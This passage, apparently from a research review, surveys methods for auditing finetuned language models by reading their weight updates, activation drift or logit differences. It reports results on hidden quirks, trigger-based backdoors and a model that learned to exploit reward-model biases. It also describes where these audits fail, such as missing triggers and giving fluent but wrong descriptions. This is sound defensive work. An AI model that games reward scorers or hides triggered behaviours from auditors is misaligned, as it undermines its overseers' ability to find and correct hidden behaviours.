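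Truncation at rank one failed on another model, which had learned to exploit 52 biases in the systems that score answers during training, such as a preference for a particular style of variable name in Python code. GPT-5 identified none of the biases from the rank-one version and three from each of the rank-two and rank-three versions. From the rank-three version, it also guessed that the behaviour was related to reward models. This model's updates had higher stable ranks than AuditBench's, so one component may have been too few. An auditor wouldn't know in advance how many components to keep.

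## Turning an update into a verbal description

Most of these auditing methods return a warning or a list of tokens, and someone still has to work out what the update does. Two other approaches try to describe the update in plain language. In one, researchers train a language model on thousands of updates whose contents they already know, then ask it about a new one. The other averages the activation drift on ordinary text and converts the average into words, without needing labelled updates.

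### Training a model to describe its own update

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, introduced a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning. They finetune many copies of a base model, each with a known answer yᵢ to a question q, such as "What topic were you trained on?" They then train one LoRA adapter, A, to work on top of every copy. Training minimises

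average over i of −log P(yᵢ | q, copy i with A added).

The question and A are the same every time, so the answers can differ only because the copies' weight deltas differ. Researchers then add A to a finetuned model that A wasn't trained on and ask the same question.

For one test, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 rank-1 updates, each with a hidden topic and a three-digit code as its trigger. One model, for example, mentioned basketball only if a message began with "Your SEP code is 432". For another test, they made 8,860 rank-8 updates, each trained on 100 stories about one invented news event, and the adapter had to produce the headline, which never appeared in the stories. They held out 100 updates from each set for testing, and a language model scored the answers from 1 (wrong) to 5 (correct).

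| Describing adapter | Hidden topics, Qwen3-4B | Headlines, Qwen3-4B | Hidden topics, Gemma3-4B | Headlines, Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 | 4.82 | 1.08 |
| Trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 | 1.16 | 4.56 |
| None (question only) | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

When the Qwen3-4B models answered 20 questions without the trigger, another language model's guesses about the topic scored only 1.38, little better than the last row. The topic adapter did about as well as 20 questions asked with the trigger. It also scored at least 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code. The adapter was trained only on rank-one updates, but it could also describe higher-rank updates and some from full finetuning, though less well in Qwen3-4B.

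But neither adapter could do the other's task. Goel and colleagues attribute this to small and uniform training sets. These scores don't show how well the method would describe a real finetune, which usually changes several things at once.

The method also failed to find triggers. When Goel and colleagues trained the adapter to report the three-digit code, it got none of the 100 test codes right in any of five models. They suggest that a model can reveal a behaviour by starting to produce it, but has to work backwards through its trigger detector to name the trigger. The failure may depend on the kind of trigger, since Khilar recovered trigger words from the weights of small models.

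The online post accompanying *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* describes an alternative that also failed, which was to train a soft prompt (a sequence of artificial token embeddings) to make one model behave like the other. The behaviour matched closely, but the soft prompt didn't resemble the true change or its trigger.

In Diff Interpretation Tuning, the describing adapter runs inside the finetuned model and never receives ΔW as an input. It may therefore respond to the activations that ΔW produces rather than read the weights themselves. Goel and colleagues leave this question open.

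### Giving an adapter's directions to a language model

*LoRAcles* (De Schamphelaere, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) takes the weights as input, without running the finetuned model. The training is self-supervised, so it needs no human labels. The researchers finetune adapters on small sets of web documents, then train a language model to answer questions about the documents from the adapters' weights. In the published training data, for example, an adapter trained on advice about asthma is paired with a request for a brief summary and an answer that mentions inhalers and wet mopping.

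The released *LoRAcle* for Qwen3-Coder-30B converts each adapter into 5,376 vectors, which are 16 singular directions for each of seven matrix types in each of 48 layers. It takes only the directions that lie in the residual stream, so every vector has 2,048 coordinates, like the model's activations.

The prompt contains a placeholder token for each vector. After an early layer, the reader replaces the activation h at each placeholder with

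h′ = h + ‖h‖ (v/‖v‖),

where v is the direction. The added vector is therefore as long as the activation already there. This discards the singular value, although labels in the prompt still give the order of the directions. The format also leaves out half of each condition-effect pair. If the toy update 2uvᵀ were in an MLP-down matrix, the reader would receive the effect u but not the condition v.

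On 181 adapters not used in training, the average loss per answer token was 1.80 with the adapter's own directions, 2.49 with random vectors and 2.68 with another adapter's directions. The adapter's own directions therefore made each answer token about twice as probable, on average, as random vectors did. The question was the same in all three conditions, so the difference can't be explained by the fact that some questions in the training data name the subject. The reader was good at identifying the subject, but it sometimes attached a fact to the wrong person or thing. The missing half of each pair may contribute to these errors, though nobody has tested that.

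### Scaling and scoring

ceselder, in *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*, trained a reader for Qwen3-14B on 25,000 adapters with ranks from 1 to 32. In an earlier version, the factor in front of each adapter's BA was α/r. With α fixed, this factor is 32 times as large at rank 1 as at rank 32. The reader never learned to use the directions, and its answers were no more probable with the right adapter than with another one. It identified none of the hidden quirks in AuditBench.

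The new version uses α/√r, which varies by a factor of only √32, or about 5.7. The reader then learned to distinguish adapters, and its AuditBench score rose to 48.2%. ceselder attributes the improvement to the more consistent magnitudes. That may not be the whole explanation, because the released reader normalises the directions anyway. The scaling factor also changes how far each adapter moves during training, so the new adapters may have contained clearer information.

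The 48.2% is 27 of the 56 models, and the reader had six attempts at each. Individual answers were correct only 13.1% of the time, and an auditor wouldn't know which of the six to believe. (Rank-one truncation, a method in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, had ten guesses per model.) The score is also somewhat optimistic because it comes from the training checkpoint that did best on AuditBench. A separate run of the same checkpoint, also with 32 directions, scored 35.7%. With only the strongest direction, it scored 8.9%.

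Using loose paraphrases of the quirks as the answer key, instead of the official descriptions, inflates scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5. For example, if a quirk is "quietly favours Russia's interests" and the key lists only "has a political bias", many wrong guesses would count as correct.

The main *LoRAcles* study reports the best results so far on AuditBench, some success at naming triggers that depend on meaning, and steady improvement as the number of training adapters grows to 100,000. It also reports that the readers' descriptions contain made-up content and cover only the most prominent changes, which limits the readers' use beyond narrow finetunes.

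### Recovering the contents as well as the subject

Naming an adapter's subject takes much less information than describing what the adapter learned about it. *From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference using adapters made from "skills", documents of instructions for a kind of task. The adapters had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.88, and only 11.6% of their energy was specific to the skill. After the shared part was subtracted, a trained encoder could pick the right document from 237 candidates for all 37 test adapters.

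Writing the document was much harder. Swadha and colleagues trained an encoder to turn an adapter's weights into a soft prompt for a language model that wrote the document. The right adapter gave this model about one bit more information per 1,000 tokens than a wrong one did, while identifying one of the 11,000 training skills takes log₂ 11,000 ≈ 13.4 bits. *LoRAcle* gained far more from having the right adapter, but it answered questions about a different kind of adapter. It also gives the directions to the model whose residual stream they belong to, which may make them easier to interpret. Nobody has compared the two designs on the same adapters.

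Swadha and colleagues got better results by attaching each adapter to its base model and training a second adapter to make the combined model write the document, much as in Diff Interpretation Tuning. For unseen skills, the generated documents contained 39–44% of the key instructions, compared with at most 1.5% when they attached the wrong adapter.

However, these adapters came from a process trained to store the document's text. When Swadha and colleagues instead trained adapters only on answers that followed the instructions, the same writers recovered 1–2% of the instructions, although the adapters still provided about half of the skill's benefit on test tasks. An update can evidently change behaviour substantially without giving the model a description it can repeat.

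### Decoding the average activation drift

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* takes the second approach. Minder and colleagues averaged the drift at the middle layer over unrelated web text, separately for each of the first five token positions, and decoded each average in two ways.

One method inserts the average into a prompt that has the model repeat words, so that the model produces a word matching the inserted vector. Across the kinds of model organism, 20–80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the finetuning data. The other method adds the average to the finetuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests, at the greatest strength that keeps the answers coherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained to love cats included a "cozy cat coffee" in its answer.

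A language model agent then received the tokens and the steered answers and had to say what the finetuning was for. It could also send a few prompts to both models. Other agents had only ordinary answers and more prompts. This table shows how often their descriptions reached two thresholds on a five-point scale:

| Agent's information | Extra prompts | Broadly correct (at least 2) | Detailed (at least 4) |
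|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The gap is large, but "broadly correct" is a low standard. For a model trained on false facts about baking, an agent could meet it by naming baking as the subject, without identifying which facts were false.

The agents' success also depended on narrow finetuning data. When Minder and colleagues mixed the documents containing false facts with an equal amount of unrelated web text, the agents averaged no higher than 2 in any setting. Companies usually train on varied data, so the 91% probably overstates how well the method would work on their models. But the narrow signal was still detectable when the activation difference also included the large amount of training that turned the pretrained model into a chat assistant. Subtracting the pretrained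 model's activations gave the agents about the same scores.

### Comparing the next-token scores

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses the models' output scores (logits) instead of their activations. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, the method subtracts the base model's logits from the finetuned model's and lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then counts how often each token appears in these lists. By default, it uses the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts. The method needs no access to weights or activations, but both models must divide text into the same tokens.

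Kocher and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B models trained on false facts about baking, with up to two unrelated documents for every finetuning document. Diff Mining produced more relevant tokens than activation differences at every ratio, and agents using its tokens scored higher. However, they decoded the activation differences with the logit lens, which Minder and colleagues had found weaker than inserting the drift into a prompt, so Diff Mining's advantage over the full method may be smaller.

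They also tested a Llama 3.3 70B model with 52 false beliefs about what scoring systems prefer. The most frequent tokens included words related to at least a third of these biases, such as "Kotlin" and "chocolate". An auditor couldn't necessarily have identified all of those biases from the tokens. "Chocolate" is a fairly good clue to the belief that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate. But "math" relates to the belief that answers score higher if they reassure users that mathematics can be difficult, which an auditor would be unlikely to guess from the token alone. The most frequent tokens also depended on the choice of text. With multilingual text, they included colour words, which relate to a bias about answers in Spanish.

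### What each method needs

| Method | From the base model | Runs the finetuned model | Sample text | Labelled updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading singular directions | Weights | No | No | None |
| Diff Interpretation Tuning | Nothing after training | Yes | No | Thousands |
| LoRAcles | Weights | No | No | Tens of thousands |
| Activation differences | Activations | Yes | Yes | None |
| Diff Mining | Logits | Yes | Yes | None |

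The trained readers take a lot of resources to prepare, and each works only with the base model it was trained for. Once trained, they can describe an update without any text that triggers the behaviour. Activation differences and Diff Mining work on a new base model immediately, but they can miss a behaviour that does not show up in the sample text.

An auditor without the base model has fewer options. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about a network's raw weights with no base model for comparison. So far they have tested this approach only on toy transformers with about 2,000 parameters.

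### Fluent descriptions that are wrong

A language model can write a plausible description of an update without using it. In Swadha and colleagues' experiment, documents from one soft-prompt writer covered 22.7% of the original's instructions when the writer received the correct encoded adapter, and 22.5% when it received another skill's. The writer relied on keywords and similar instructions that it also received, and did not use the encoded weights.

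Repeating the reading with the wrong adapter catches this error, but not every error. A reader's description can depend on the right adapter and still get details wrong, as when *LoRAcle* attaches a fact to the wrong person. Even in the documents that Swadha and colleagues obtained by running the adapter, 39% of the instructions had no support in the original.

The tokens found by activation differences and Diff Mining can reflect real effects of finetuning but mislead about its purpose. Kocher and colleagues found that mixing ordinary web text into the finetuning data often raised the scores of pornographic words. An agent might conclude that the model had been trained on pornography, when the data was mostly about baking. Comparing the model with a harmless finetune on similar web text would help to avoid this mistake.

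A description can also be correct without coming from the update. Swadha and colleagues had an agent compare a base model with the same model plus an adapter trained on expert play in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and write instructions for playing. The base model won 65% of games with these instructions. It won 67% with instructions the agent wrote when it had no adapter to study and relied on the game's rewards. Good instructions were therefore no evidence that the agent had learned anything from the adapter.

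They then trained adapters with arbitrary habits, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move. Agents that could run these adapters stated the right habit in 10 of 12 sessions and never stated the wrong one. Since no one could guess such a habit from the game, these results are much better evidence that the description came from the update.

Reading the weights directly didn't identify the habit. The logit lens ranked the habit's command first among the words for the update's singular directions, but it also ranked that command first for an adapter trained without the habit. The activation drift was more specific to the habit after Swadha and colleagues subtracted the average drift of three ALFWorld adapters. At one layer, "inventory" then ranked first for the adapter with the habit, and 447th and 5,113th for the other two. They chose that layer after seeing the results, so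 the exact ranks probably overstate how well the method separates the adapters.
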